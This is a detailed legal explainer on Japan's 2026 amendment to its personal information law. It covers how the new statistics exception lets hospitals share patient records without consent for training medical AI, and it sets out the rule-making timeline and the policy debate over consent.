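# Japan's 2026 privacy law amendment, health records and the training of medical AI

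## What Japan changed in 2026 and how health records were governed before

The Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), which dates from 2003, is Japan's general privacy law. It applies to companies, hospitals and public bodies. An independent regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), writes the detailed rules under the act and enforces them. In July 2026 the Diet, Japan's parliament, amended the act so that a hospital may give patients' records to another organisation without their consent if the recipient uses them only to produce statistics, or for artificial intelligence (AI) development that counts as producing statistics. This statistics exception takes effect by mid-July 2028, and the older rules apply until it does.

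On 7 April 2026, Japan's Cabinet approved a bill to amend the personal data law for the Diet to consider. MLex's *Japan cabinet approves bill to amend personal data law for parliament submission* (2026) reported this correctly that day, but many early reports wrongly said the measure had become law in April. The bill was still before the Diet in May, when Baker McKenzie (2026) advised businesses on it.

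The exception can cover data that has not been anonymized, another point people often get wrong. *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告* (Watanabe 渡邉, 2026), a law-firm newsletter that goes through the new act article by article, describes the lower house session of 12 May. Members asked whether an organisation could obtain unpublished medical histories with names attached, and the government said it could. The government also told the Diet that it would not limit in advance the personal information a recipient may receive, or require providers to process records before sharing them. But it said a provider breaks the law by carelessly passing on names that the recipient plainly does not need and that are easy to delete.

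The error probably comes from the government's description of the exception as a rule for making statistics and similar results that no longer correspond to any particular person. That condition applies only to the results of the analysis, so the records being analyzed may still include names and addresses.

According to Ochiai (2026), in *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research*, the amendment lets one organisation pass personal data to another for statistical purposes whether or not the data was ever public. It separately lets organisations collect sensitive information that is already public, such as an illness someone has described in a newspaper interview. Some readers have mistaken "already public" for a limit on the whole exception.

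### The calendar

The amendment came out of a review of the APPI that the government must hold every three years. The PPC began this review in November 2023 and in March 2025 proposed sharing data without consent for statistics, including AI development, according to *個人情報保護法の概要 及び いわゆる３年ごと見直しの検討状況*, slides for a government health-data panel published by the Cabinet Office (内閣府, 2025). The proposal had been public for more than a year before the bill reached the Diet.

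| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | The Cabinet approves the bill and submits it to the Diet |
| 26 May 2026 | The lower house passes it |
| 10 July 2026 | The upper house passes it, and the bill becomes law |
| 17 July 2026 | The government promulgates it as Act No. 56 of 2026 |
| 17 January 2027 | The first penalty provisions take effect |
| By mid-July 2028 | The main part takes effect, including the statistics exception |

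The provisions that take effect in January 2027 are mostly criminal. They increase the penalties for leaking or misusing personal data and create a new offence of acquiring it by improper means. The surcharge, a new administrative penalty based on the gain from a violation, takes effect with the main part of the amendment.

Sources differ by a day on the final deadline. A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) gives 17 July 2028, and Watanabe gives 16 July. The statute sets a limit of two years counted from the day of promulgation. If 17 July 2026 counts as day one, the period ends on 16 July 2028, which favours the earlier date. Anyone who needs the exact day should check the statute, and then the Cabinet order that will fix the actual start. Cabinet orders and rules have yet to settle much of the detail, and in August 2026 the regulator,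 the PPC, published a draft overview of these outstanding matters, *資料1 個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について* (2026).

### One hospital record in three forms

Most of the argument over the exception depends on a few legal categories, which an invented patient helps to distinguish. Hanako Sato was born on 14 March 1961 and lives in Matsumoto. Her hospital holds her insurance number, a chest CT scan from June 2024, blood results that include one extreme value, and a diagnosis of pulmonary alveolar proteinosis, a rare lung disease.

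All of this is personal information. The *Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2003), in the government's English version from Japanese Law Translation, defines the term as information about a living individual that can identify that person, either alone or when easily matched with other information. The definition also covers anything containing an official identifying code, such as a health insurance number.

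Sato's record is also sensitive personal information. The APPI includes medical history in this category, along with race, creed and criminal record. A Cabinet order adds medical test results and the fact that a doctor treated someone or prescribed a drug. The category therefore covers almost everything in a hospital's clinical systems. An organisation normally needs consent even to collect such information.

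The hospital can alter the record in two ways that change its legal status. It can produce pseudonymously processed information by removing names, official codes and similar identifiers, so that nobody can tell whose record it is without matching it against other data. Anonymously processed information must meet a higher standard, under which nobody can identify the person or restore the original record.

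| Form | Sato's record | Sharing without consent under the older rules |
|---|---|---|
| As the hospital holds it | Hanako Sato, born 14 March 1961, Matsumoto, insurance number, CT scan, all blood results, pulmonary alveolar proteinosis | Only under an exception in the act |
| Pseudonymously processed | Patient K-5521, woman aged 63, CT scan, all blood results, pulmonary alveolar proteinosis | Not with third parties, though the hospital may use it jointly with partners it has named |
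| Anonymously processed | Woman in her sixties, main CT findings, blood results without the extreme value, "lung disease" | With anyone, if the hospital publishes what kinds of information it contains |

The diagnosis is removed only in the last row because a rare disease can identify a patient in a small city even without a name. The Cabinet Office's (内閣府) slides *次世代医療基盤法の施行状況と今後の対応について* (2024) show the same distinction in a separate law for certified processors of medical records, which requires anonymous processing, but not pseudonymous processing, to remove unusual values and the names of rare diseases. This removal is a real loss for anyone training a diagnostic model, since unusual cases are often the most useful training data.

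The statistics exception applies to the record in the first row.

### What a developer could do under the older rules

Suppose a company wants to use Sato's scan, and a hundred thousand others, to train software that reads chest images. Three rules restrict this. The hospital may not use her record for anything beyond the purpose it was collected for. Treatment, insurance claims and running the wards count as obvious purposes, but building a product does not. The hospital also may not give her data to a third party without her consent, and the company may not acquire her sensitive personal information without it.

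Asking for her consent would satisfy all three. Consent has no built-in limit on commercial use, and it is workable enough for future patients. It is harder to get for archived records because patients stop coming once their treatment ends. A hospital that wanted to use ten years of scans would have to trace and ask a huge number of people. The health ministry (厚生労働省, 2024), in *「医療デジタルデータの AI研究開発等への利活用に係るガイドライン」について*, circulated guidelines on medical data for AI research that describe this as unrealistic in many cases. The guidelines give no figures for how many patients could be reached or would refuse, so this is a judgement from practice, though a believable one. A hospital cannot use an opt-out instead. The APPI lets a business that notifies the PPC share ordinary personal data unless people object, but it excludes sensitive information from this scheme.

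The academic research exception removes the need for consent where a research institution handles data at least partly for academic purposes and does not unjustly harm the people concerned. Companies can also receive records under the exception. A university hospital may give records to a company if the two are doing academic research together, and an ordinary hospital may give records to a university, which may then share them with a company in the same joint project.

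The purpose test limits commercial developers. Under the PPC's guidelines, product development is not academic research, and the parties to a joint project need consent if its real aim is a commercial business. A developer could therefore work out a method with a university and then lose its legal basis for using the data without consent as the method became a product. Deloitte Tohmatsu Risk Advisory (2024), in *諸外国における医療データとテクノロジーの活用状況と日本の医療機関に求められる今後の対応*, lists a related complaint from data users, that data obtained for academic research seldom becomes the company's own. The complaint is consistent with the rule, though the slides don't include a count of such cases.

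The act also did not count a public hospital outside a university as a research institution, however much research its doctors did. The 2026 amendment expressly adds hospitals but does not change the purpose test. Ochiai thinks the addition settles a long-standing question about hospital-based clinical research.

A different exception, for public health, applies only if the use is specially necessary to improve public health and consent is difficult to obtain. In the PPC's example, a hospital gives case records to a drug company that is studying how a disease works. Good treatments are lacking, and the company's findings will be widely shared. Official guidance differs on what counts as "difficult". The health ministry's guidelines describe this example only for patients who have moved and left no contact details. In Cabinet Office slides from a year later, consent also counts as difficult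 to obtain if a shortage of time or money would hold up the research.

This exception is generous to a drug company looking for the cause of a disease. It fits a company selling image-reading software much less well, because the exception is justified by results spreading through medicine, and licensing a trained model for a fee does not obviously spread them. The guidelines treat transfers from hospitals to companies on this ground as exceptional. The amendment loosens the second condition so that "reasonable grounds" for not seeking consent satisfy it, even where asking is possible. The PPC's 2025 proposal gives the example of a transfer with names removed and a confidentiality agreement in place.

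A hospital could instead hire the developer. Under an entrustment, a contractor processes data on the hospital's behalf and under its required supervision. The APPI does not treat the contractor as a third party, so no consent is needed. A developer could label a hospital's scans, analyse them, or build a model for that hospital to use. According to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), however, the contractor may use the data only for the client, not for its own purposes. Watanabe considers training a general-purpose model, or a model for another client, to be outside the contractor's remit, and sees a similar problem where a contractor mixes several clients' data for its own analysis. Entrustment is therefore of little use to a developer whose product depends on pooling scans from many hospitals.

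Until now this restriction has depended mainly on the hospital's duty to supervise the contractor. The amendment applies it directly to the contractor, so a developer that trains its own model on a client's records without the client's knowledge will itself violate the act.

Anonymously processed records have no such limit on the purposes they can be used for. Once a hospital has processed records to the PPC's standard, published the kinds of information they contain and told the recipient what it is getting, a company may train a commercial product on them without anyone's consent. The quality of the data holds developers back, because processing removes details such as Sato's rare diagnosis and extreme blood result. Data users quoted by Deloitte Tohmatsu Risk Advisory also object that they cannot link anonymized records belonging to the same person or check them for accuracy. For instance,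 a developer could not link Sato's scan to a biopsy at another hospital two years later to learn whether the first reading was right.

### Pseudonymous data and the 2024 guidelines

Pseudonymous processing came closest to what a product developer needed. It keeps the clinical detail, and the APPI lets a hospital use its pseudonymized records for a new purpose without consent, even one unrelated to the original purpose. Product development is among the permitted uses. The hospital may not identify or contact the patients, and it may not give the data to third parties.

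It may, however, share the data with a company through joint use. The partners announce in advance who they are, which data they will use and why, and who is responsible for managing it. The act then treats them as a single organisation for these purposes.

Much of the health ministry's guidance is about how to do this in practice. A group led by Ryuji Hamamoto of the National Cancer Center finished the guidelines in March 2024, and the ministry circulated them on 30 September. They cover clinical data that hospitals already hold and products that hospitals, universities and companies develop together, chiefly diagnostic AI software. They sort projects into purely academic, mixed, and purely product development, and match legal grounds to the stages of developing a device. A project might start under the academic exception and move to pseudonymous data when it turns to building the product.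 The guidelines also set out how to pseudonymize clinical notes, physiological tests, images and genetic results. For example, they treat the hospital's chart number as a code for linking records, not as an official identifier.

Even so, the route was laborious and not entirely secure legally. Every hospital had to process its own records, revise its stated purposes and name its partners, which is manageable for a project with three hospitals but much harder with fifty. Ota (太田, 2024), in *医療データの利活用に関する最近の動向*, a set of slides from the medical device industry, warns that joint use differs from joint research and in some cases cannot justify supplying data to a company for product development. The guidelines also lacked the force of law. The health ministry (厚生労働省, 2024) answered questions about their status in *「医療デジタルデータの AI研究開発等への利活用に係るガイドライン」の留意点について*, a notice of December 2024, saying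 that it had circulated them for reference. The guidelines also left several subjects for later work, including transfers to recipients abroad, data from clinical trials and the legal risks of generative AI.

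## How the exception works, from hospital record to trained model

Suppose it is autumn 2028 and the statistics exception is in force. Hanako Sato's hospital belongs to a group that holds chest CT scans of 100,000 patients, each with a radiologist's written report. A company wants to use the scans and reports to train a tumour detector, software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, and sell it to hospitals across Japan. Nobody has asked the patients for consent, so the group may hand over the scans only if training the detector counts as "statistical processing" (統計作成等), a term defined in Article 2(13) of the amended APPI, and both sides meet the conditions in Article 30-2.

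### The five elements of statistical processing

The government confirmed in the Diet that AI development can fall within the definition, although its text does not mention AI. The definition covers making statistics and similar work, which means taking a large amount of information, extracting details about the items in it, and analysing them by classification, comparison or other means to produce information about the trends or characteristics of the whole. The product must not be information about an individual, and the PPC must have specified the processing in its rules as carrying little risk to people's rights and interests. Watanabe divides the definition into five elements, and the detector has to satisfy all of them.

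The detector easily meets the requirement of a large amount of information. Watanabe says that an analysis of 100,000 people's purchases qualifies but a judgement of one person's creditworthiness does not. The definition sets no minimum number, which could matter for rare conditions. A developer interested in Sato's lung disease might find only thirty scans in the whole group, and couldn't tell from the definition whether thirty is enough.

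Extraction and analysis describe training reasonably well. The software converts each scan into numbers, estimates where a tumour might be, compares its estimate with the radiologist's report and adjusts its internal settings, called parameters, to reduce the error. It repeats this many times across all the patients. The company ends up with a file of parameters reflecting which patterns in a scan tend to accompany a tumour. This is information about the trends of the whole collection, so the detector meets the third element too, whereas software that built up a profile of each patient would not.

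The fourth element, that the product must not be information about an individual, is harder to check. A model's parameter file contains no row for Sato, but the model can sometimes retain traces of the records it was trained on. The government told the Diet that a developer who had done the necessary processing and taken reasonable technical precautions would not automatically break the law if some link to a person remained. In practice, compliance will therefore depend on the developer's precautions as well as the finished model.

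The fifth element leaves the final scope to the regulator. Because the definition covers only the low-risk processing that PPC rules specify, the exception has no content until those rules exist. The PPC outlined its approach on 1 October 2026 in *政令・規則の整備に向けた基本的な考え方(案)について②*, a paper on the planned orders and rules. It describes statistical processing as making statistics or AI models that no longer correspond to particular people, with proper arrangements in place to:

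- prevent use for other purposes;
- prevent unlawful sharing with third parties;
- keep the data secure and stop anyone from restoring the original data;
- delete data that is no longer needed.

The PPC treats these arrangements as part of the definition of statistical processing. If the final rules do the same, the work of a company without them would not count as statistical processing, and the hospital group would have shared its patients' records without a legal basis. The group would therefore have good reason to examine the company's systems before sending any scans.

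### Two permissions that reports confuse

Article 30-2(1) permits collecting sensitive information that is already public, and Article 30-2(5) separately permits sharing data, whether public or not. The CT project depends entirely on Article 30-2(5), since hospital scans are not public.

The permission to collect public data would matter to a company that gathers text from the web. If a patient describes her lung cancer in a newspaper interview or on an open profile, the company may collect that description, provided it has announced its name and what it intends to make. It must collect the information solely for its own statistical processing or to supply someone else's, and the information must be public at the moment of collection. According to Watanabe, a company that takes the same diagnosis from a closed database cannot rely on Article 30-2(1), even if the patient has told a newspaper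 about it.

An organisation that has collected public medical information under Article 30-2(1) may pass it to a developer under Article 30-2(5). The developer cannot then use Article 30-2(5) to pass the information on to anyone else.

Article 31-3 extends similar rules to data from which the provider cannot identify anyone, such as browsing histories or location records tied to a device. A health app might hold smoking diaries under advertising identifiers without knowing who wrote them. If the detector company can match the diaries to people it knows, they become personal data when it receives them, and the company must follow the same limits on use and onward sharing that apply to the scans. Watanabe reads the article as closing a loophole for data that becomes personal only after a transfer.

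### Handing over the scans

The hospital group first has to decide what it may send. Under Article 30-2(5), it may share data only where the company needs to handle it for statistical processing. According to the PPC's October paper, the group may not provide data that carries a high risk of harm, is unnecessary for the purpose and is not technically difficult to delete.

Sato's insurance number clearly fails this test. Her blood results probably fail too, because a detector that reads images doesn't need them and the hospital can leave them out of the export. Her scan passes, and so does the radiologist's report, because the software learns from it what a specialist saw. A name typed in the middle of the report is harder to judge, because finding every such name in 100,000 free-text documents takes effort. Whether hospitals should have to remove names in every case is a separate dispute.

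To judge what the company needs, the group must know what the company plans to build. The PPC recommends that the two sides confirm and record the intended product, the data items it requires and the company's safeguards. The recommendation is not binding, but the government told the Diet that a provider may face a surcharge if it simply believes the recipient's account and that account turns out to be false.

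The two sides then state in a paper or electronic agreement that the transfer takes place under Article 30-2(5). The company may handle the data only for statistical purposes. It could not, for instance, take the scans both to train the detector and to find patients for a drug trial.

Both sides must also publish their names and a description of the planned work before the transfer, but neither has to write to Sato. The company must keep its notice up for as long as it handles the data. If it later wants to use the scans to train software that detects rib fractures, both sides must in principle announce the change in advance, so the company cannot widen the project alone. A change of company name can be announced promptly afterwards.

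Once the company receives the scans, it has legal duties separate from its contract. It may use them only as far as the published work requires. Watanabe gives examples of uses that would break the equivalent rule for public data, including sales, scoring individuals, and moving data from a research team to a commercial team for a purpose the company has not announced. The company may sell the finished detector if it meets the definition, because the limits apply to the patients' data and the detector is the intended product. If someone could recover Sato's scan from the detector, the company could no longer treat it as free of personal information.

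The company may not pass the scans to another developer. A second company that wanted them would have to make its own agreement with the hospital group and publish its own notice. The first company can still use contractors, for example to label the images, as long as it supervises them. Under Article 30-2(14), the company also has the APPI's usual duties to secure data and supervise employees.

The duty to delete could be awkward for a maker of medical software. If the detector starts missing tumours on a new type of scanner, its engineers will want to re-examine the original scans to find out why. A developer can argue that it needs the scans for as long as the product is on the market, but that might mean keeping them for decades.

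### When the developer is abroad

If the company is based in California, the hospital group can use the exception only if the company has arrangements that meet the PPC's standard for foreign recipients. The hospital group must ensure that equivalent protection continues after the transfer and publish information about the measures that maintain it. This duty to publish replaces the ordinary rule in Article 28(3), under which a provider tells individuals about such measures on request, so Sato would have to look for a published notice.

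A Japanese company that trains its detector on rented computers overseas remains the recipient of the data, and the computing firm may be its contractor. The government told the Diet that the exception does not relax the existing rules on moving data abroad here. If a foreign government might gain access to the data, the company needs either the patients' informed consent or contracts and supervision strong enough to manage the risk. Getting consent for 100,000 archived scans is hardly realistic, so in practice the company would have to rely on contracts. In that answer, the government did not explain how a contract could restrain a foreign government, so storage in Japan is the safer choice for a hospital group worried about this risk.

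### The same project by entrustment

The hospital group could instead hire the company to build a detector for the group's own use. This would be an entrustment, so the group would not need the exception.

| | Entrustment | Statistics exception |
|---|---|---|
| Company's legal position | Contractor working for the hospital group | Third party with its own published purpose |
| Public notice | Not required | Required from both sides |
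| Hospital group's duty to supervise the company | Yes | No |
| Limits on using the scans | The contract and, newly, Article 30-3 | Article 30-2 |
| Detector for sale to other hospitals | Outside the contractor's task | Allowed if the work meets the definition |

Watanabe explains that choosing the exception over entrustment frees the hospital group from supervising the company but requires publication and a special agreement. He advises organisations to ask first whether entrustment is enough. It probably is for a single hospital group that wants a tool for its own radiologists. The exception makes more sense when fifty independent hospitals pool their scans, because entrustment is poorly suited to such a project.

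Article 30-3 contains the new direct ban on contractors reusing data, with narrow exceptions for legal obligations and emergencies. The PPC explains the change by citing cases in which contractors used data for themselves and the client's supervision was inadequate. Watanabe counts training models for other clients, improving the contractor's own product and building the data into a database of industry knowledge as uses outside the task. In his view, a contract clause about "service improvement" would not make them acceptable.

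The ban also affects detectors already in use. If a hospital uses the finished software through the company's online service, and the company keeps the hospital's scans to train the next version for all its customers, the company breaks Article 30-3. To use the scans lawfully without consent, it would need a separate transfer under Article 30-2(5), with a new agreement and new notices. The amendment has no transitional rule that treats old contracts as compliant, so hospitals with long software contracts will have to check what those contracts let the supplier do.

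Article 58-2 relaxes most of the APPI's duties for contractors that only follow instructions, such as a firm that digitizes old X-ray films exactly as the hospital tells it to. The contract must specify how the contractor handles the data and give the client ways to monitor the work. The contractor must still keep the data secure and may not use it for other purposes. A company designing a tumour detector makes too many decisions of its own to qualify.

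### A general model and an output about one patient

Developers train a tumour detector on data from many patients, but hospitals use it on one patient at a time, so it is hard to tell whether the exception covers it. In their article-by-article commentary on the bill, *令和８年改正個人情報保護法案逐条解説*, Watanabe, Koshida, Iwata and colleagues (2026) base the distinction on whether the output returns to an individual. Taken literally, their test would exclude almost all diagnostic AI, because a diagnosis always concerns an individual.

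The statute supports a narrower reading. The test in Article 2(13) is what the processing produces, and training produces a model. The PPC likewise describes making an AI model that no longer corresponds to any particular person. When members of the Diet asked about using the results of AI development in hiring, lending or insurance, the government pointed to the existing ban on improper use and to the laws of each sector. It did not say that such uses would retroactively disqualify the training from the exception. Training the detector therefore probably qualifies, even though every later diagnosis concerns a patient.

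The diagnosis itself needs no exception. When a doctor runs the detector on Sato's new scan, the hospital is handling her data to treat her, so the ordinary rules apply. The result, "suspicious area in the left upper lobe", is personal information and goes into her record.

The exception applies less clearly to other forms of medical AI. Watanabe says that learning general patterns from large amounts of data may fall within it, but that AI which estimates each person's health risk and shows it to that person needs careful examination. He warns that fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller dataset) can become handling information about an individual if it uses one person's preferences or behaviour. He has the same concern about retrieval, in which a language model looks up stored documents and uses them to write an answer. The table applies these views and the wording of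 Article 2(13) to hospital projects. Watanabe does not discuss testing, a second hospital's scans or counting patients, so those rows are inferences from the article's text.

| Activity | Likely position under the exception | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Training the detector on 100,000 patients' scans | Covered | The PPC's final definition of low-risk processing |
| Testing it on scans kept out of training | Probably covered, because the result is an accuracy figure | The software makes a temporary prediction about each patient |
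| Fine-tuning it on 3,000 scans from a second hospital | Probably covered | How few patients still count as a large amount of information |
| Fine-tuning a model to follow one patient's disease | Not covered | Little |
| Training a model to predict the risk of a stroke | Possibly covered | Whether the intended use on individuals affects the classification |
| Calculating Sato's own stroke risk | Not covered, though her hospital may do it to treat her | Little |
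| Answering a question about Sato from her files | Not covered, though her hospital may do it to treat her | Little |
| Counting how many patients' files mention a side effect | Possibly covered | The system still holds every file in readable form |

The rows on stroke show where the uncertainty lies. A model that predicts strokes and one that finds tumours can be built in the same way, from many patients' records and known outcomes. If the PPC looks only at the trained model, it should treat them alike. It could instead use the low-risk element to exclude models whose main purpose is to score individuals, perhaps because an insurer would find a stroke score more useful than a marked scan. The government has told the Diet that scoring individuals is not statistical processing, but it did not make clear whether this covers building the tool as well as using it.

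Linking records raises a similar problem. To teach the detector which suspicious areas were cancer, the company may want to connect Sato's scan to her biopsy, done two years later at another hospital. Watanabe doubts that the exception will readily permit matching the same person across several services, or matching people one by one against a company's own database. Yet the PPC justifies the exception by citing the growing need to analyse data from several organisations together. A link made only to label a training image leaves no information about Sato in the finished model, so the definition seems to allow it. But the link also creates a fuller record of Sato than either hospital held. Developers need a clear answer because biopsy results show whether a tumour was malignant much more reliably than a radiologist's first impression does.

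The act does not single out generative AI, as Watanabe and colleagues note in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成AI* (2026), so a hospital chatbot has no category of its own. Training it on a million reports to learn general medical language may count as statistical processing, but letting it search a patient's file does not. A supplier whose product involves both will have to consider each separately when deciding which data it may use.

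### The other changes to consent

The amendment also changes three exceptions that do not depend on statistical processing. They matter for health data that the statistics exception does not cover, but a commercial developer could not easily use any of them in its place.

The looser "reasonable grounds" test in the public health exception applies to using data for a new purpose, collecting sensitive information and sharing data with a third party. Watanabe suggests weighing the public benefit, the urgency, the alternatives, the disadvantage to the person and whether the decision could be explained afterwards, and recording the reasons. Unlike the statistics exception, this one does not require a statistical result, so it could help a body that needs to trace particular patients during an outbreak. The company selling the tumour detector would still have to show that its use of the scans was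 specially necessary to improve public health.

Once hospitals count as academic research institutions under Article 16(9), the hospital group in the CT example could work with the company, without a university partner, to study whether detectors miss small tumours more often in older patients. The purpose test stays the same, so the company would need another legal basis, such as the statistics exception, once it started building a product to sell.

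A new exception covers handling that clearly matches the person's wishes. It applies where the circumstances in which an organisation obtained the data show that the use is not against the person's will and so does not harm their rights. This includes uses plainly necessary to perform a contract with the person. The standard examples are a booking site that sends a guest's details to the hotel and a bank that sends a customer's details abroad with a payment. The test is whether the person would reasonably expect the use, and a sentence buried in general terms of use is not enough to meet it.

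A natural medical parallel would be sending Sato's records to a specialist she has asked to see. Training a commercial detector would not be one, because few patients having a scan expect a software company to receive the images. The PPC must define the covered cases in its rules, and both houses of the Diet asked it to prevent organisations from interpreting them too broadly. For children under 16, a legal representative generally makes decisions about consent in the patient's place.

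### Where the PPC's rules stand

The PPC has published its plans in stages. Its paper of 31 July 2026 set out what it would do after the bill became law. Yoshida (2026), in *改正個人情報保護法に備える*, a security company's guide for IT departments, reports that the paper included a roadmap for bringing the law into force. A draft overview followed on 26 August, and a paper of 1 October covered the exception, contractors and the reporting of data leaks. As of early December 2026, these are still drafts, and the public record contains no final rules on the exception.

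The October paper also leaves no part of the exception to a cabinet order. Under the paper's plan, PPC rules will define low-risk statistical processing, the content and form of public notices, and the standard for foreign recipients. The PPC will explain the need test, with examples, in guidelines and in questions and answers. A hospital deciding whether it may send a patient's postcode or date of birth will therefore depend heavily on guidance, which usually arrives after the rules.

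Rijo (2026), in *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data without consent*, reports that under the draft, the notice for each data-sharing deal would be a single web page that names both parties and that search engines can read. A patient could then find the hospital group's deal with the detector company by searching for the hospital.

The PPC is separately revising its general security guidance, which will matter to the company because the APPI's security duties apply to data received under the exception. 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *個人情報保護委、安全管理の「手法の例示」に多要素認証など追加へ*, reports that the PPC agreed a draft on 28 October. The draft adds three examples of good practice: multi-factor authentication, tighter limits on administrator accounts and a general ban on reusing passwords. Organisations had reported 830 leaks from unauthorised access in the first half of October. The public could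 comment on the draft until 27 November.

The Diet has given the PPC instructions that are hard to reconcile. In a supplementary resolution, a non-binding statement on how the government should apply the law, the lower house committee asked that statistical processing not be interpreted so narrowly that the exception loses its practical scope. The upper house committee asked for a "proper" interpretation and for full attention to the risk that AI models identify people or infer sensitive facts about them. The lower house's wording favours including the stroke model, but the upper house's gives the PPC a reason to hesitate.

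The upper house committee also asked the government to revise the medical guidelines and explain how the exception fits with doctors' duty of confidentiality and the ethical rules for research on people. The health ministry told the Diet that a transfer under the exception does not automatically excuse a breach of confidentiality. Compliance with the APPI counts in the hospital's favour, but the overall justification for each disclosure still matters. Until the government revises the guidelines, the hospital group could meet every condition in Article 30-2 without knowing whether its doctors may lawfully release the scans.

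## The case for letting developers use health records without consent

The statistics exception began as a proposal from the PPC. In its policy paper of 9 January 2026 on what the bill should contain, the PPC said it would reorganise the consent rules according to whether a use of data affects the rights and interests of the person concerned. It considered that making statistics hardly affects those rights and interests, provided there is a guarantee that the recipient will use the data for nothing else. Other supporters put more weight on the practical arguments that hospitals cannot get consent from many of their past patients and that patients gain from research that would otherwise not happen.

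### Who backed the change

The PPC published a first version of this reasoning in February 2025. By mid-April, eight experts and 22 organisations had commented on its plans, including business federations, consumer groups and the national associations of doctors, dentists and pharmacists. The PPC's summary does not attribute the comments. One commenter called the relaxation for AI development a proposal industry had long awaited, but insisted that it belonged in a single package with surcharges and lawsuits by consumer groups. Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, welcomed the rethink, which it had requested, and asked the PPC not to burden companies excessively. The Cabinet took up the plan in June 2025 and again in its national AI plan that December.

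In the lower house, the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) voted for the bill along with the Japan Innovation Party, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai, a young party focused on technology. According to Watanabe, these parties wanted wider use of data but also clear rules and effective enforcement. One LDP member proposed extra safeguards, including guidelines for medicine and other sectors, and asked that hospitals tidy their data before sharing it. The Centrist Reform Alliance and Sanseito opposed the bill.

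### Why a statistic might not need consent

On 27 January 2026, the PPC's secretary-general argued to a government panel that the law exists to protect individuals' rights and interests, so it can reasonably apply different rules to uses of personal data that carry different risks. According to the minutes, *第16回データ利活用制度・システム検討会* (デジタル行財政改革会議, 2026), the secretary-general compared training AI, where a developer analyses a large amount of data to find tendencies in it, with using data to push products at a particular person, or to assess that person and discriminate against them.

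If an employer learned that Hanako Sato has a rare lung disease, it might refuse her a job. The consent rule lets her stop her hospital from disclosing the diagnosis to the employer. But when a company trains a tumour detector on her scan and 99,999 others, nobody decides anything about her. Unless the model retains some information about her, she is in the same position as if the company had never used her scan.

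Once doctors start using the detector, most of the people it affects will be patients whose records were not used to train it. Suppose it misses a tumour in a man who has his first scan in 2030. Sato could not have protected him by withholding her consent in 2028. He needs rules on how well the software must work and how hospitals may rely on it, and those rules can apply whether or not the developer asked patients for consent to train on their records.

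One commenter criticised the older law more sharply, writing that Japan had put great emphasis on consent without checking whether it really protected people, and had demanded it even where it protected nobody. The criticism has some force for archived scans. A patient who signs a broad form at reception learns little about what a developer will do with her scans years later, so her signature may satisfy the law without giving her much control.

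Some supporters of the change disagreed with the PPC about what consent is for. Another commenter accepted that exceptions should depend on how directly a use affects people, but wanted the law to start from a person's right to decide about their own information. On that view, Sato loses something when her scan leaves the hospital without her knowledge, even if nobody acts on it. The law should probably give her a way to object if she has such a right, but good safeguards may be enough if her only interest is in avoiding harm.

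The PPC's plan is closer to the second position. A commenter who welcomed the exception had asked for individual notice or publication, an opt-out and a right to see the data. The PPC chose publication, which its slides for the January panel list as one of the exception's conditions. The plan's new, easier right to demand that an organisation stop using data applies only to two other cases, children under 16 and facial recognition data.

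### Named records on the way to the model

The PPC's argument concerns the finished statistic or model, but the consent rule it relaxes governs the transfer of records. When a hospital group sends 100,000 scans to a developer, the developer holds a second copy, which it may pass to a labelling contractor and store with a cloud company. Employees at any of these companies could look up a neighbour, and criminals could break into their systems. Either could expose Sato's illness long before the detector exists, even if the detector itself turns out to be harmless.

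In an urgent letter written with the country's medical informatics society, the Japanese Medical Science Federation told the PPC that it had grave concerns about the bill's effect on privacy (*２０２６年 個人情報保護法改正案「統計・AI 例外（第 30 条の 2 第 5 項）」を懸念する意見書*, 日本医学会連合, 2026). A commenter had written in 2025 that hospitals handle medical information strictly even when treating patients, and that sending named records to third parties without consent would depart sharply from that practice. The commenter added that some recipients would be businesses with a poor understanding of privacy and security.

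The PPC replies that the exception controls the recipient as well as the result. The secretary-general told the January panel that it was very important to guarantee that the final user keeps to the permitted purpose, and that publication would make companies accountable to society for what data they use and why. The written agreement and the limits on use and onward sharing have the same aim. A violation could lead to a surcharge if it involved more than 1,000 people and the company had not taken reasonable care to prevent it. The PPC's slides for the panel give examples of such violations, including reselling the records unaltered and using them to target advertising for clients.

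The government chose not to make hospitals delete names in every case, because of the work involved. It also chose not to make recipients hold a certificate, because it thought that requirement would defeat the purpose of the exception.

This reply is fairly convincing about a company that deliberately misuses records for profit, since the law forbids the misuse and can take away the profit. It is weaker on accidents and break-ins. The PPC had considered surcharges for companies that suffer a cyberattack after spending too little on security, but its secretary-general said it had shelved the idea because the criteria were vague. The PPC also postponed letting consumer groups sue, so the bill reached the Diet without that part of the single package one supporter had called for.

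Supporters can fairly add that consent would not make the transfer safer. Even if every patient signed a form, the scans would go to the same company and sit on the same servers. Hospitals already send identifiable records to contractors without asking patients. The danger of extra copies is therefore mainly a reason to improve security and remove names.

Requiring consent protects a patient in one way that data security cannot, because she can refuse to let the developer have her record at all. That could matter a great deal to someone whose former husband works for the developer. For most patients, the strength of the PPC's case depends on how well the recipient protects the records. This is much harder to judge in advance than whether a tumour detector counts as a general model.

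### Past patients and consent bias

The supporters' simplest argument is that it is hard to ask former patients for consent, a difficulty the health ministry had already described in its 2024 guidelines. A representative of Japan's drug manufacturers told the January panel about another problem, with consent that patients have already given. The health ministry and the Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development hold data that patients have agreed to let others reuse. In quite a few cases, the representative said, it is unclear whether that agreement covers companies, so the data goes unused. The representative hoped the exception would allow its use.

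The industry giving this testimony wants the data, and it gave no count of the datasets. Still, the problem is plausible, because a consent form written for university researchers ten years ago may not mention companies. The exception would resolve that doubt in the companies' favour. It would be harder to defend if a patient had agreed to university research but expressly refused commercial use, because the hospital would know her wishes.

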